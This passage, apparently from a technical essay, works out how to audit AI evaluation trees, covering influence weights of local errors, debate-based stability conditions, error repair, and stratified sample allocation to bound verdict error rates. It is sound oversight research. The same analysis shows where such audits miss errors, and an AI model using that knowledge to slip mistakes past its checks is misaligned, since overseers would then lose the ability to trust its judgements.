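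The local method takes more expert time because 13,400 node audits are enough to check every node in 60 trees, and checking a tree node by node takes longer than reading the document. It is also harder to pass. The average node error rate in the running example is about 0.25%, eleven times the limit, so the expert would expect to find 33 errors in a sample that passes only if it has none.

### Influence

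The union bound counts every local error as if it made the final verdict wrong, but many local errors don't. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 reasoning traces from five AI models into graphs showing which earlier steps each step draws on. In the models trained to reason at length, most of the wrong steps never contributed to the final answer. An AI judge marked the steps, so some of the marks are wrong. A reasoning model can correct itself, which a node in an evaluation tree usually can't do, so a local error may be more likely to make the final verdict wrong in a tree.

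Influence, λ, accounts for this. Call a local error decisive if the verdict is wrong but would have been right without that error. If every wrong verdict has at least one decisive error, there cannot be more wrong verdicts than decisive errors. A tree has nₕ pₕ local errors at height h on average, and a share λₕ of them are decisive, so

top-level error rate ≤ Σ nₕ λₕ pₕ = Σ Wₕ pₕ.

The **influence weight** Wₕ = nₕ λₕ is the number of nodes per tree at level h multiplied by their influence. When the local error rate at that level rises by one point, the bound rises by Wₕ points. If every λₕ is 1, the formula reduces to the union bound.

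### When errors grow on the way up

A simple model shows how influence depends on depth. Suppose every node above the leaves has k children, and a wrong answer from one child makes the parent's answer wrong with probability τ (tau). An error at depth d has to survive d steps to reach the root, so its influence is τᵈ. There are kᵈ nodes at that depth, and their influence weight is

W = kᵈ × τᵈ = (kτ)ᵈ.

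The product kτ is the chance that some child's error makes its parent wrong, relative to the chance that any one child is wrong. If kτ is above 1, each level down adds more expected error than the level above it. If kτ is below 1, each level adds less, and the total stays bounded at any depth. With a local error rate of p at every level, that total is at most p / (1 − kτ).

The difference grows quickly with the height of the tree. As an example, consider a tree with eight children per node and a local error rate of 1% everywhere. If τ is 0.1, kτ is 0.8, and the bound is 3.0% for height 3, 4.0% for height 6 and never above 5%. If τ is 0.2, kτ is 1.6, and the bound is 9.3% for height 3 and 43% for height 6. This gives a conditional answer to whether errors accumulate, which Leike and colleagues left open.

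In the running example, a τ of 0.1 gives these weights:

| Height | Nodes per tree | Influence λ | Influence weight W | Local error rate | W × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.30% |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2.00% |
| Whole tree | 224 | | 1.7 | | 2.44% |

The weighted bound on the top-level error rate is about 2.4%, compared with 55% from the union bound. Almost three quarters of the local errors occur at the leaves, but the leaves contribute less than 2% of the weighted bound, while the root contributes 82%. An audit plan should therefore divide audits across levels according to the weights more than the node counts.

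The τ of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the bound depends heavily on τ. The bound is 3.3% at a τ of 0.2, 4.9% at 0.3, and 11% at 0.5. An evaluator who needs a bound below 5% therefore has to know that τ is no higher than about 0.3.

Errors in real trees can also spread in ways the model leaves out. In the book-summary system of Wu and colleagues, each node received its own text and, to help it follow the story, earlier summaries from the same depth. A mistake at one leaf, such as confusing two characters, can therefore cause errors at later leaves and reach the root by several routes, so its influence would be higher than τ³.

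Repeating a judgement can dampen errors, and Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents to do this. The healthcare review gives a formula for three judges who vote: if each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For a leaf with an error rate of 0.2%, that is about 0.001%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the review's approximation gives 0.06%, about fifty times as much. Three copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so most of the theoretical gain may not appear.

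### How the combining rule limits the damage

The size of τ depends partly on how a parent combines its children's answers. If the parent's answer is yes only when every child's answer is yes, one false "no" is enough to turn a correct yes into a no. A majority vote can still be correct when several children are wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe this with a number ρ (rho, not the correlation within a tree). A combining step is **ρ-stable** if the parent is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each child is wrong with probability at most ε, however the children's errors are correlated. When a yes verdict requires a yes from all n children, and yes is the right answer for each, ρ is n.

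The paper's example of a stable step is the question of whether most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. The answer changes only if about a quarter of the supporting studies are flawed. If each has at most a 2% chance of being flawed, then on average at most 2% are, and the chance that the flawed share reaches 25% is at most 2/25, or 8%. So ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If there were 99 studies and their flaws were independent, the chance of the answer changing would be far below one in a million.

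No combining rule can have a ρ below 1, because a single fault may make all the children wrong together, and the parent is then wrong as often as they are. So an evaluator who relies on kτ being below 1 is assuming that the children's errors are scattered.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, defined stability for deep trees. Their method starts from a verdict and moves down one child at a time, choosing each child with a probability that depends on how strongly the combining rule reacts to it. If the verdict is wrong, the path ends at a wrong leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in a tree with d steps. For a ρ of 4 and three steps, that is 1 in 64. With 99 children per node, the tree would have 970,299 leaves, but 191 paths would find a wrong leaf at least 95% of the time when the verdict is wrong. They also proved that no method that learns about human judgement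 only by asking for judgements can do substantially better.

This result assumes that the combining steps follow a fixed rule and never fail, so all errors start at the leaves. In the running example, the nodes above the leaves have the highest error rates, and the guarantee wouldn't cover their mistakes.

One part of the method would carry over, the rule that an AI loses the debate if its answer depends on too thin a margin, such as a claim that exactly 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion. An evaluator could likewise withhold a verdict whenever one changed answer would reverse it. This would lower the influence of single errors but leave some documents without a verdict.

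### The Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had earlier put a similar condition on a whole procedure instead of a single step. They consider a procedure that asks for human judgement at many points, where people may disagree, so that each question has some probability of a "yes". If every one of T judgements shifts by an amount of order 1/T, the shifts can add up to a large change in the result. To rule this out, they require the procedure to be **K-Lipschitz**. Replace the judge with any other judge, and compare the two:

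change in the probability of a final "yes" < K × largest change in the probability of "yes" on any one question.

Every procedure with T steps satisfies this for some K proportional to T, as the union bound shows. The useful case is when K stays small as T grows. In the running example, if each node is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, the union bound limits the top-level error rate to 224ε, and the weighted bound with τ = 0.1 limits it to 1.7ε. The sum of the influence weights therefore corresponds to K.

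The Lipschitz condition and the influence weights are not interchangeable, because the condition has to hold for every input and every possible replacement judge, while the weights are averages over the trees in a batch and the errors that actually occur in them. The weights could sum to 1.7 even if one wrong leaf always reverses the verdict on a small class of documents.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that two competing AI debaters can settle a question with a number of human judgements proportional to K², however long the procedure is. The constants are far too large for a real audit, since the protocol as written would need millions of human answers to a single disputed question even when K is 1. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing how the number of judgements scales.

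It also takes K as given. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the claims a developer would have to defend to show that a system trained by debate is safe. One is that small changes in the inputs do not change the outcome. They were not sure how to support this claim and left the space for its evidence blank.

### Estimating influence by repairing errors

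An evaluator can measure influence by repairing errors. When a local audit finds a wrong node, the expert writes the right answer. The AI system then reruns the nodes above it, with everything else unchanged, and the evaluator records whether the verdict changes. Repairing a leaf in the running example takes three reruns. The share of repairs at a level that change the verdict is an estimate of λ for that level.

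An AI system may answer the same question differently the second time, so the evaluator should also rerun the same nodes without the repair, as a control, to see how often the verdict changes anyway. Wu and colleagues found that moving the points at which their program cut a book into passages produced significant variation in the summaries.

*AgentEval* (2026) reports a test of this kind on AI agents doing multi-step tasks. In 30 failed runs, it replaced the step blamed for the failure with a reference answer and evaluated the later steps again. The later steps scored better in 26 of the runs, but the paper notes that this mixes the effect of the repair with the AI judge's reaction to better context. A sample of failures also cannot be used to estimate λ, because it excludes every error that did no harm. To estimate λ, the evaluator has to repair errors found in random audits, whether or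 not the verdict was wrong.

#### Errors that act together

Repairing errors one at a time can mislead when several act together. Suppose a parent takes the majority of five children and four of them are wrong. Repairing any one of the four leaves three wrong, so the parent's answer stays wrong and each error appears harmless. The tree then has no decisive error, and the weighted bound does not count its wrong verdict.

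*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports a related effect in chat systems that keep a memory of the conversation. An early error could reach later answers through the stored memory or through the user's later questions. The two routes overlapped, and the paper suggests that once one had produced the error, opening the other could add little. Measuring how much one route adds when the other is already open can therefore understate the effect it would have by itself.

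Planting a single error in a correct tree fails in the opposite case. One wrong child out of five never changes a majority, so the test would show no influence, even though three such errors together would reverse the answer. Buhl and colleagues raise the same worry about AI-written research papers, where errors that each look harmless may do damage together.

The expert can audit every node of a tree and repair the errors one after another until none is left, while the evaluator counts each repair that turns a wrong final verdict into a right one. If a tree without local errors gives the right final verdict, this procedure counts every wrong one at least once, but it takes longer than a whole-tree audit.

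#### Too few errors to learn from

A better system makes fewer errors to repair. In the running example, an expert would need about 500 leaf audits, or 33 hours, to find one wrong leaf. Suppose 15,000 leaf audits, which take 1,000 hours, find 30 errors, and none of the repairs changes the verdict. The influence of a leaf error could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, almost a hundred times the 0.1% in the table. At a leaf error rate of 0.2%, the leaves alone could then add 3.8 percentage points to the weighted bound.

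Learning influence from the audit sample therefore does not reduce the number of audits needed. To prove a 5% bound this way, the evaluator needs about 13,400 random local audits without a decisive error, while the union bound needs the same number without any error. Learning influence does give a good system some chance of passing. The system in the running example would pass 23% of the time instead of practically never. Fewer local audits are enough only if the evaluator already has good grounds for believing that influence is low.

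*H²R* (2026) met the same shortage of errors in mathematics problems where a model answers two preliminary questions before the final one. Stronger models rarely got the preliminary questions wrong, so the researchers measured the effect of such errors in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered the final question correctly 57.1% of the time when both earlier answers were right and 23.8% when both were wrong. Part of this gap may exist because hard problems are hard at every step. A weak model's errors may also spread differently from a strong model's rarer ones.

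Planting errors gets around the shortage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran teams of AI agents on the same questions with and without a planted error. They estimated how much each agent's output shifted when its input shifted, then combined these local estimates along the workflow to predict the effect on the final output. Across six workflows, including a hierarchical one, the predicted sensitivities had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly.

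This is good evidence that local measurements can show where a workflow is most fragile. It is weaker evidence for a numerical bound, because Yu and colleagues measured how much the output's content changed, not the probability that the answer was wrong. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones.

Some kinds of error can also spread much further than average. In *AgentEval*, lost context had an average downstream amplification factor of 3.2. If such failures are rare, a small sample of repaired errors may contain none of them, and the estimate of λ will be too low.

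### What local audits cannot see

Both bounds assume that a tree with no local errors gives the right verdict. Experts cannot find out whether this assumption is false by doing more local audits.

For example, a model took an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. The leaf can pass its local audit, and the nodes above it also pass if they repeat its account faithfully. If the verdict depended on whether anyone had proposed to the heroine at that point, it would be wrong even though all 224 nodes were right given their inputs.

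The split can also go wrong even when every leaf has all the text it needs. Buhl and colleagues point out that an argument may define the same term differently in different sub-claims. For example, a successful medical trial might mean in one leaf that the patients improved, and in another that they completed the treatment. Each answer is correct by its own definition, but combining them gives a false conclusion, and a judge who sees only leaves would not notice. In other cases, no node covers the aspect of the work that matters.

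The weighted bound therefore needs another term:

top-level error rate ≤ s + Σ Wₕ pₕ,

where s is the share of trees that would give a wrong verdict even if every node were right.

Whole-tree audits can detect these failures, but 59 clean ones are enough to give a 5% bound on wrong verdicts from any cause, and the evaluator then doesn't need the formula. Local audits can reduce the work a proof requires only if the evaluator can bound s with less work than whole-tree audits take.

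An audit could give the expert more context. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers refer back to the book, but decided against it because their models could read only a limited amount of text and it would have made the labellers' task harder. In the running example, an expert who read all ten passages under the same height-1 node would need about 27 minutes per leaf instead of 4. The expert would then probably catch the mistake about the dance, but not an aspect that the whole tree leaves out.

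Another option is to check the split itself. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide an evaluation and another look for aspects the division omits. This may well improve the split, but the second agent may miss the same things as the first. Bounding s would still require an unassisted expert to check a random sample of the splits against the original task. If every tree uses the same fixed set of questions, the expert only has to review one list for omissions, which is much less work than reading 59 documents. But the expert would still need a sample of documents to check for failures that depend on the document, such as the missing chapter context.

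## Theory: dividing audits across levels to estimate the error rate

An evaluator who knows the influence weights needs only the local error rate at each level to compute the weighted bound, and can divide the audits across levels freely. In the running example, with τ = 0.1, the division that takes the least expert time needs about 204 hours to estimate the bound with a typical error of one percentage point. Drawing nodes at random from the whole batch takes more than 3,000 hours for the same precision. Such an estimate is weaker than a bound that holds with 95% confidence, but the mathematics is simpler.

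### Sampling each level separately

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here every level of the tree is a stratum. If the expert audits nₕ nodes at height h and finds kₕ errors, the evaluator multiplies each observed error rate by that level's influence weight and adds the results:

estimate = Σ Wₕ × (kₕ / nₕ).

Suppose the expert audits 49 leaves, 64 nodes at height 1, 85 at height 2 and 231 roots, and finds 0, 1, 1 and 5 errors. The estimate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/64 + 0.3 × 1/85 + 1 × 5/231, or 2.8%. Dividing the seven errors by all 429 audits would give 1.6%, which is meaningless because the sample contains far more roots per leaf than a tree does.

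Each observed rate is right on average, so the weighted sum is too. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, proves this for weights that are shares of a population and so add up to 1. The influence weights add up to 1.7, but the proof needs only weights that are fixed in advance. Because the samples from different levels are independent, their variances add:

variance = Σ Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ.

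S is the standard deviation of errors at a level. Each node is either right or wrong, so S = √(p(1 − p)), which is close to √p when errors are rare. In the running example, S is 0.045 for leaves and 0.14 for roots. The square root of the estimate's variance is the **standard error**, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The variance formula holds even if errors cluster within trees, as long as the expert draws nodes at random from the whole level and not tree by tree.

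### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

Equal allocation, the simplest plan, assigns the same number of audits to every level. Proportional allocation assigns each level audits in proportion to its weight. Neither depends on how much the items within a level vary, though this variation can determine which plan works better.

Cochran shows this by estimating the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities (19.6 million) from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of 2.4 million. Splitting the cities into the 16 largest and the other 48, and sampling in proportion (6 and 18), reduces it to 1.4 million. Taking 12 from each group reduces it to 1.0 million, because the variance in population is almost ten times as high among the largest cities as among the others.

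For a fixed number of audits, the best division makes each level's n proportional to its W × S. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation because Neyman proved the result in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). For Cochran's cities it also gives 12 and 12. When errors are rare, S is about √p, so if two levels have the same weight but one has four times the error rate, that level gets twice as many audits.

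Neyman needed the rule for a survey of working-class families in Poland, where some districts had many workers and others hardly any. Kadane notes in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* that Tschuprow and Kowalsky had already published it in the 1920s, and that Gram had anticipated them in 1883.

### Adjusting for the cost of an audit

Neyman allocation doesn't account for differences in audit time, but in the running example a root audit takes 45 minutes and a leaf audit takes 4. Let cₕ be the minutes per audit at height h, and let v be the variance the evaluator will accept. The evaluator minimises the total time Σ cₕnₕ subject to Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ = v.

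Lagrange's method adds the constraint to the total time, multiplied by an unknown number μ (mu):

L = Σ cₕnₕ + μ (Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ − v).

At the minimum, a tiny change in any nₕ leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each nₕ is zero:

cₕ − μ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ² = 0, and therefore nₕ = √μ × WₕSₕ/√cₕ.

The number of audits at a level is thus proportional to W × S divided by the square root of the cost. To find μ, the evaluator puts this nₕ back into the constraint, which gives √μ = (Σ WS√c)/v. The full solution is

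nₕ = (WₕSₕ/√cₕ) × (Σ WS√c)/v,

minimum total time = (Σ WS√c)²/v.

The derivative also explains why the solution works. It can be rearranged as Wₕ²Sₕ²/(cₕnₕ²) = 1/μ, which has the same value at every level. The left side is the reduction in variance from one more minute of expert time at that level. If this reduction were larger at one level than at another, the evaluator could lower the variance by moving time from the second level to the first.

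Cochran reaches the same rule through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which shows that for every possible plan

(Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ) × (Σ cₕnₕ) ≥ (Σ WS√c)².

The product of variance and time is never less than the right-hand side, and equals it only when n is proportional to WS/√c. The same division therefore also gives the smallest variance for a fixed amount of expert time. With 100 expert hours, the smallest possible standard error in the running example is 1.4 percentage points.

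### The running example

For a standard error of one percentage point, v is 0.01², or 0.0001.

| Height | W | S | Minutes per audit | W × S × √c | Audits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 0.2 | 0.045 | 4 | 0.018 | 49 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.071 | 6 | 0.035 | 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.099 | 15 | 0.116 | 85 | 21 |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 0.140 | 45 | 0.939 | 231 | 173 |
| Total | 1.7 | | | 1.107 | 429 | 204 |

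Squaring 1.107 and dividing the result by 0.0001 gives about 12,260 minutes, or 204 hours. Auditing the roots takes 85% of that time, although fewer than one node in 200 is a root.

Other plans reach the same precision at these costs:

| Plan | Leaves | Height 1 | Height 2 | Roots | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of nodes | 39,815 | 3,981 | 597 | 199 | 3,351 |
| Equal | 208 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 243 |
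| Neyman, ignoring cost | 17 | 27 | 58 | 270 | 221 |
| In proportion to W | 48 | 48 | 72 | 240 | 206 |
| Cost-adjusted | 49 | 64 | 85 | 231 | 204 |

Equal allocation takes 19% more expert time than the best plan. Neyman allocation needs the fewest audits, 372, but too many of them are slow root audits. Allocation in proportion to W does almost as well as the best plan, partly by luck. In this example the levels with higher error rates also have longer audits, so S/√c is nearly the same at every level and the best allocation is nearly proportional to W.

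Sampling each level in proportion to its node count is an easy mistake to make, since it is the same as drawing nodes at random from the whole batch. It uses more than 2,600 audit hours on leaves, which hardly affect the weighted bound.

If the top-level error rate were 2.4%, reaching the same standard error with whole-tree audits would take 238 audits and about 3,100 hours. The time saved by dividing audits across levels depends on the influence weights being right, and the 204 hours do not include checking how the trees divide the work.

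The precision is also uncertain, because the 429 audits would find about six errors on average, nearly all at the root. The 49 leaf audits would find none 91% of the time, and an evaluator who estimated S from the sample would then put the leaves' S at zero and report a standard error that is slightly too small. If the root audits found no errors, the reported standard error would be far too small.

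### How rough the inputs can be

The evaluator never knows S exactly, but dividing the audits does not require exact values, because the hours needed change little near the best plan. Kadane uses this to explain why rough rounding works well in practice. If the evaluator guesses error rates at the three lower levels that are four times the true rates, the S values it uses there are about twice the true ones, and the audit needs about 6% more hours than the best plan for the same precision. More generally, if wrong guesses distort the ratio of audits between any two levels by at most a factor of two, the audit takes at most 12.5% more time. For a factor of four, it takes at most 56% more.

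An evaluator who distrusts the guesses can also mix proportional and Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper in a Statistics Canada journal, studies designs on the line between the two. It proves that a flat region exists near the optimum and finds that the usual choice, the midpoint, is not always the most effective.

Because of the flatness, an imperfect division of the audits adds little to the standard error, but their total number can still be too small. If the root error rate were 4% instead of 2%, the 429 audits would give a standard error of about 1.35 points instead of 1, even if the evaluator had divided them optimally.

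### Small levels and whole numbers

The formulas so far assume that each level has infinitely many nodes. In a finite batch with Nₕ nodes at height h, each term of the variance is multiplied by 1 − nₕ/Nₕ, because a node that the expert has checked is no longer uncertain. This replaces v in the solution with v + Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/Nₕ. With 10,000 trees, the correction reduces the time needed by about 2%.

With few trees the change is larger, and the formula can give more audits than there are nodes at a level. For a batch of 100 trees and a standard error of half a percentage point, it gives 103 root audits. Kadane's remedy is to audit every node at such a level and recompute the plan for the others. The expert then audits all 100 roots, and the audits at the lower levels rise from 22, 28 and 38 to about 27, 34 and 46. The total is about 92 hours, of which the roots take 75.

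At the other extreme, the formula may assign only one audit, or none, to a level. The university lecture *Optimum Allocation* notes that estimating the variance at a level takes at least two audits at that level.

Whole-number plans can satisfy such limits exactly. Wright's US Census Bureau report *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016) uses the fact that going from m − 1 to m audits at a level reduces the variance by W²S²/(m(m − 1)). The procedure starts with one audit at each level and gives each further audit to the level where it reduces the variance most, until the estimate is precise enough. It can also start from a chosen minimum at each level and stop at a chosen maximum. Ordinary rounding does nearly as well for hundreds of audits, but whole-number plans matter more in small samples. In one of Wright's examples, with a budget of $55, one version of the procedure stopped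 at ten items with a dollar unspent, and spending that dollar on an eleventh item cut the variance by almost 5%.

Kadane ranks the candidates by variance reduction per unit of cost. In the running example, after one audit per level, the first three additional audits go to roots, the fourth to height 2, the fifth to a root and the sixth to height 1. Wherever the expert stops in this order, no other plan of the same or lower cost has a smaller variance.

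Kadane wanted this method for an audit of a government database, where the time per item was so uncertain that the cost estimates could have been wrong by a factor of five. The ratios between costs were easier to guess, and the order of the list depends only on those ratios. The same may well be true of expert audits of AI judgements. The method requires a random order within each level, and the decision to stop must not depend on the results. Kadane does not cover cases where a wrong item takes longer to investigate than a right one, which seems likely when an expert has to establish exactly what a node got wrong.

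### Pilot samples

S depends on the error rates, which the audit is meant to estimate. Neyman proposed a preliminary enquiry to estimate S, but warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than sampling in proportion to size.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes a two-stage procedure of this kind. The expert audits ten items in every stratum, then the evaluator estimates S from the results and divides the remaining audits by Neyman allocation. Before computing S, the evaluator adds 0.5 to each stratum's error count and 1 to its audit count, so ten audits without an error give a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, instead of zero.

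The evaluator should not simply pool the two stages afterwards. When the pilot happens to find errors, S comes out high and the level gets a large second sample, which dilutes the unlucky pilot. When the pilot finds none, the second sample is small and the lucky pilot keeps its weight. The pooled error rate is therefore too low on average, which is the dangerous direction for an audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this by counting the pilot nodes only as themselves and using the second sample to estimate all the others:

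error rate = [X + (N − m) × q] / N,

where X is the number of errors in a pilot of m nodes and q is the error rate in the second sample. The result is right on average, but in a level with 2,000,000 leaves the pilot then has almost no effect on the estimate. An evaluator can keep more of its information by fixing its weight before it starts, at one fifth for example, because a weight that does not depend on the results cannot cause the bias.

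In the running example, a pilot would take more time than it could save. Ten audits at each level take almost 12 hours and have a 69% chance of finding no errors. Without a pilot, the evaluator could assume the same error rate at every level. S then drops out of the formula for n, which becomes proportional to W/√c. This plan takes 213 hours to reach the same precision as the best plan, only 4% longer. The evaluator would still need a realistic error rate for the roots to choose the total number of audits.

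A pilot helps more when S varies more between levels. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group. With n observations in total, a pilot of about n^(2/3) observations, or about 100 out of 1,000, comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case result. This rule assumes two groups and equal costs, so it is only a rough guide for an evaluation tree.

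An AI judge's scores can also replace a pilot. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being right, its predicted variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the evaluator can average these predictions over a stratum to get S. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested a rule of this kind. The rule helped when it moved human labels to strata where outcomes differed, but did harm when it left too few labels in a stratum that still contributed much of the uncertainty. A judge that is confidently wrong about a whole level would cause this failure.

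### A level with no errors in the pilot

When a pilot finds no errors at a level, the estimated S is zero, so the formula assigns no further audits to that level. Suppose the expert starts with 50 audits at each level of the running example. The audits find no errors at the leaves 90% of the time, and none at the roots, where the error rate is 2%, 36% of the time. When they find none at the roots, the formula assigns no further audits to the level that matters most, and the estimate is about 0.4% instead of 2.4%.

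Yamin proves that in the two-group experiment the worst-case variance of this plug-in rule is infinite for every finite pilot. In simulations based on four real field experiments, with pilots of 30 people, its average loss was infinite in six of nine cases. An estimate of S that is above zero but much too small also leaves a group with too few observations. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that with a small pilot Neyman allocation can do worse than an even split, particularly when the groups are about equally variable or when extreme outcomes are common.

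Guaranteeing every level a minimum share of the audits prevents the worst outcome. Yamin calls this a blunt safeguard, because the evaluator sets the minimum before seeing any data. A large minimum wastes audits even when the pilot was informative, and a small one gives little protection.

A better remedy is to compute S from the highest error rate the pilot has not ruled out. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, uses the "rule of three": after n audits without an error, the evaluator assumes an error rate of 3/n, which is roughly the 95% upper bound. For 50 clean leaf audits this is 6%, so S is about 0.24, more than five times its true value. The leaves then get about 260 audits instead of 49, but leaf audits take little time, so the whole plan takes only about 6% longer. Yamin's own rule uses the midpoint of a confidence interval for S. After 50 clean leaf audits that would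 be roughly 0.12, which adds about 2% to the plan's time.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, instead add a safety margin to every estimated S. They study a related problem, dividing a budget among AI judges with different prices, and prove that the margin does little harm when the budget is large. For small pilots, the margin is too large to be useful. With four levels, 50 audits at each and a 5% failure probability, it is 0.49, while the S of a yes-or-no error cannot exceed 0.5, so the evaluator would get nearly the same plan as without a pilot.

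Farahat's own audit shows why a stratum that looks clean still needs checking. An AI model had labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, for an estimate of how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the advertisements it marked as remote really were, so checking only those would have made the labels look accurate. But the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs. These were in the much larger group it had marked as not remote, and they tended to be better paid, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low. An evaluator could likewise split a level of the tree into nodes with a yes answer and nodes with a no answer, and have the expert audit both.

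Neyman considered a similar shortcut for the Polish survey, leaving out districts where only 5% of people were workers. He advised against this as a general rule, because such districts could together hold as many workers as the others, and those workers' families might live quite differently. The same concern applies to leaves, which have few errors each but number 2,000,000 in the batch.

### Wrong influence weights

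A wrong W makes the estimate wrong, because the evaluator multiplies every observed error rate by W, whereas a wrong S only makes the audit less efficient. A pilot cannot determine W, because a good system makes too few errors to estimate it from.

The weights also strongly affect the audit time. If τ is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the weights from leaf to root are 5.4, 1.8, 0.9 and 1. A standard error of one percentage point then requires about 2,508, 1,078, 481 and 434 audits at those levels and 721 hours, three and a half times as long as before. If the evaluator learned that τ was 0.3 only after completing the 429-audit plan, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about four percentage points, mostly from the 49 leaf audits.

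An evaluator who is unsure about τ can use the highest plausible value both to plan the audits and to weight the estimate. If the weights are too high, the estimated error rate will also be too high on average, which can make a good system fail but won't make a bad one pass.

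## Theory: dividing audits to prove a bound

A good estimate of the weighted error Σ Wₕpₕ does not prove that the error is low. In the running example, the expert spent 204 hours on 429 audits and found seven errors, which gave an estimate of 2.8%. The 95% upper bound from the same sample is about 5.4%, so the evaluator could not state that the error is at most 5%. A plan that divides the audits by a different rule would prove the 5% bound with 102 audits, taking 51.5 hours, if the expert found no errors.

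### Why Neyman's rule gives no guidance

Neyman allocation uses S to divide audits among levels. It gives no way to divide them if a plan passes only on a clean sample, because the observed S is then zero at every level in every passing sample.

Guessing S avoids this problem, but a deeper difference between estimation and proof remains. An estimate has to be precise at the system's actual error rates, while a proof has to rule out every combination of error rates that would exceed *t*, including those the evaluator considers unlikely. If the evaluator is sure the leaves are perfect and audits none of them, the sample would look the same even if every leaf were wrong. Leaves with a weight of 0.2 could therefore add 20 percentage points to the weighted error undetected.

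### A separate bound for each level

The obvious plan is to bound each level by itself and add up the results. If an expert finds no errors in n audits at a level, the error rate there is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ, because (1 − p)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−np). With H levels there are H chances for a bound to be wrong, so the evaluator allows each of them only δ/H. The weighted error is then at most

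Σ Wₕ × ln(H/δ)/nₕ.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) uses the same construction to find the best of several systems, with bounds that stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results.

To minimise the audit time Σ cₕnₕ while keeping this sum at *t*, the evaluator can reuse the Lagrange calculation for the variance, with W²S² replaced by W × ln(H/δ). The solution is

nₕ proportional to √(Wₕ/cₕ),

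minimum total time = (ln(H/δ)/t) × (Σ√(Wc))².

In the running example, with τ = 0.1, a *t* of 5% and 95% confidence, this means auditing about 212 leaves, 173 nodes at height 1, 134 at height 2 and 141 roots, which takes 171 hours. Splitting δ unequally, with 3 of the 5 percentage points going to the roots because their audits take the longest, reduces the time to about 158 hours.

Most of the waste, however, comes from adding the four bounds, which assumes that every level is at once as bad as its own sample allows. If that were true, each clean sample would have had at most a 1 in 80 chance, and all four together about 1 in 41 million.

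### One bound for all levels

A joint bound asks only how likely the whole sample is to be clean. Because the expert draws each audit at random from its level, that probability is

P(clean) = Π (1 − pₕ)^(nₕ) ≤ exp(−Σ nₕpₕ).

Let r be the largest value of Wₕ/nₕ at any level. Then Wₕpₕ is at most r × nₕpₕ at every level, so the weighted error is at most r × Σ nₕpₕ. If the weighted error is above *t*, Σ nₕpₕ must be above t/r, and the chance of a clean sample is below exp(−t/r). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound. After a clean sample, with confidence 1 − δ,

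weighted error ≤ ln(1/δ) × largest Wₕ/nₕ.

The level with the fewest audits for its weight sets the bound, and further audits at any other level do not lower it. Every level therefore needs at least

nₕ = Wₕ × ln(1/δ)/t

audits, and the cheapest plan gives each level exactly that number. The cost of an audit does not appear in the formula. Cheap leaf audits are no reason to do more of them, because they can't make up for missing root audits.

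With *t* = 5% and 95% confidence, the multiplier ln(1/δ)/t is 59.9. The plan is to audit 12 leaves, 12 nodes at height 1, 18 at height 2 and 60 roots.

| Height | W | Separate bounds: audits | Hours | Joint bound: audits | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaves) | 0.2 | 212 | 14 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 173 | 17 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 134 | 34 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 3 (root) | 1 | 141 | 106 | 60 | 45 |
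| Total | 1.7 | 660 | 171 | 102 | 51.5 |

The joint plan never takes longer than separate bounds, whatever the weights and audit times. Its total time is (ln(1/δ)/t) × ΣWc, while the separate plan takes (ln(H/δ)/t) × (Σ√(Wc))². The separate plan takes at least as long because ln(H/δ) is at least ln(1/δ), and (Σ√(Wc))² expands to ΣWc plus products that cannot be negative. The two times are equal only if there is a single level. With four levels and 95% confidence, the separate plan can take up to 5.9 times as long, and in the running example it takes 3.3 times as long.

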